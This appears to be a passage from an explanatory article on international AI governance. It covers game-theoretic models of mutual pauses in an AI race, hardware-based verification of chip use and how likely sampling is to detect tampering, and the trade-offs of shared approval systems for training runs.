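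The thresholds fall when losing is less bad or when the players are less certain how capability affects who wins. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, equally capable players can sustain a mutual pause at any C above about 0.8.

The pause in this model is less demanding than the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. If both states pause, one still wins and its system is always safe, so they lose only speed. If instead neither state got anything while a ban lasted, and a state that broke it was certain to win, that state would expect 0.85 − 0.15C from breaking it. The ban would then hold only if C were above about 5.7.

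Roussel and colleagues say that room for a moratorium appears limited but may be growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. These are evidence that the worry has spread, but they don't measure the value a government would put on C. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which suggests that official concern can also fall. Two of the seven researchers work for the institute that published the statement, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

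The two models differ less than they seem to. In both, fear of a shared disaster may not stop the two sides from racing when each expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful mainly because their model allows the rival to pause too.

### What verification would have to detect

If rivals are each willing to pause only if the other does, they need a way to check that the other has paused. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to detect than ideas. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used without giving them unrestricted access to its contents.

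Inspectors would have to know where the powerful chips were, including any that lacked the device, and detect secret factories, stockpiles and tampering. Each side would also have to trust the device, which is hard if the other side designed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs don't match.

Another proposal is to test a random one in a thousand finished devices very thoroughly. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, this would catch at least one 63 percent of the time. With 100 chips the chance is under 10 percent, and with one it is 0.1 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training run than at stopping the theft of a model, since one compromised device might be enough to copy it out. For smaller breaches, inspectors would have to rely on other safeguards, such as tracking chips through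 the supply chain, and on intelligence agencies.

Detecting a breach quickly may matter as much as detecting it at all. Aarne and Petrie consider two states that could keep the present balance of power, worth 1 to each, or break the agreement and try to win a race worth 1.5. Suppose that losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If breaking the agreement first gives a state a 75 percent chance of winning, the attempt is worth 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, and it stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 11 percent. If late detection raises the chance of winning to 90 percent, that threshold rises to about 26 percent. If quick detection holds the chance of winning to 60 percent, breaking the agreement is worth less than keeping it even with no risk of catastrophe.

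Tan also warns that monitoring can increase the danger near the end of a race to AGI. While both sides are years away, reliable monitoring reassures them, because each can see that the other isn't about to win. If monitoring later shows that one side is nearly there, the other may rush out an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing. Verification would therefore work best with some guarantee to the side that is behind.

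### Who approves the approvers

The case for shared approval is strongest where one developer is much more reckless than the rest. If the other developers could veto a dangerous training run, and the chips enforced the veto, they could stop the run before anything irreversible happened. None of the American or European arrangements in the table gives developers this power.

An approval system with that much power would itself be dangerous, because a government that issued operating licences for chips could switch off its critics' computers as easily as a reckless laboratory's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so users would lose access only if all of those states refused. This would protect users well against a single abusive government, but it would also let one friendly government protect a reckless developer.

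They discuss a similar difficulty with systems in which chips enforce the rules. In their basic design, every approving state must sign a change to the rules. Requiring unanimity to approve projects makes a group cautious, but requiring it for new restrictions lets the state most comfortable with risk decide how strict the system can be. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a majority could renew it. No single state could then end the existing restrictions by refusing to sign, but any of them could block stricter ones.

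Requiring approval can also delay defences. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the software's owners repair them or help criminals break in. If approvers take three months to decide, and criminals get a similar model from somebody else after one, defenders spend two months at a disadvantage. Approvers could reduce this disadvantage by letting some defenders use the model first, although they would then be choosing whom to protect.

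Approval requirements may burden smaller companies more than established ones, because the cost of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size. Under the White House accord, the participating companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know the subject best, but they have an interest in standards that suit their own systems and are expensive for newcomers to meet.

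Finally, developers may move to places the rules don't cover, or fall behind competitors already there. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, points to the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a plan to pursue it with more than $53 billion of investment. Nobody knows the real risks, but suppose, using invented figures, that approval cuts the chance of a catastrophe from a given amount of work from 2 percent to 1 percent, while the same work carries a 5 percent risk where nobody checks it. Approval would then reduce the total risk only if less than a quarter of the work moved. If work outside the rules carried no more than the original 2 percent risk, approval would reduce the total risk as long as any work stayed inside.
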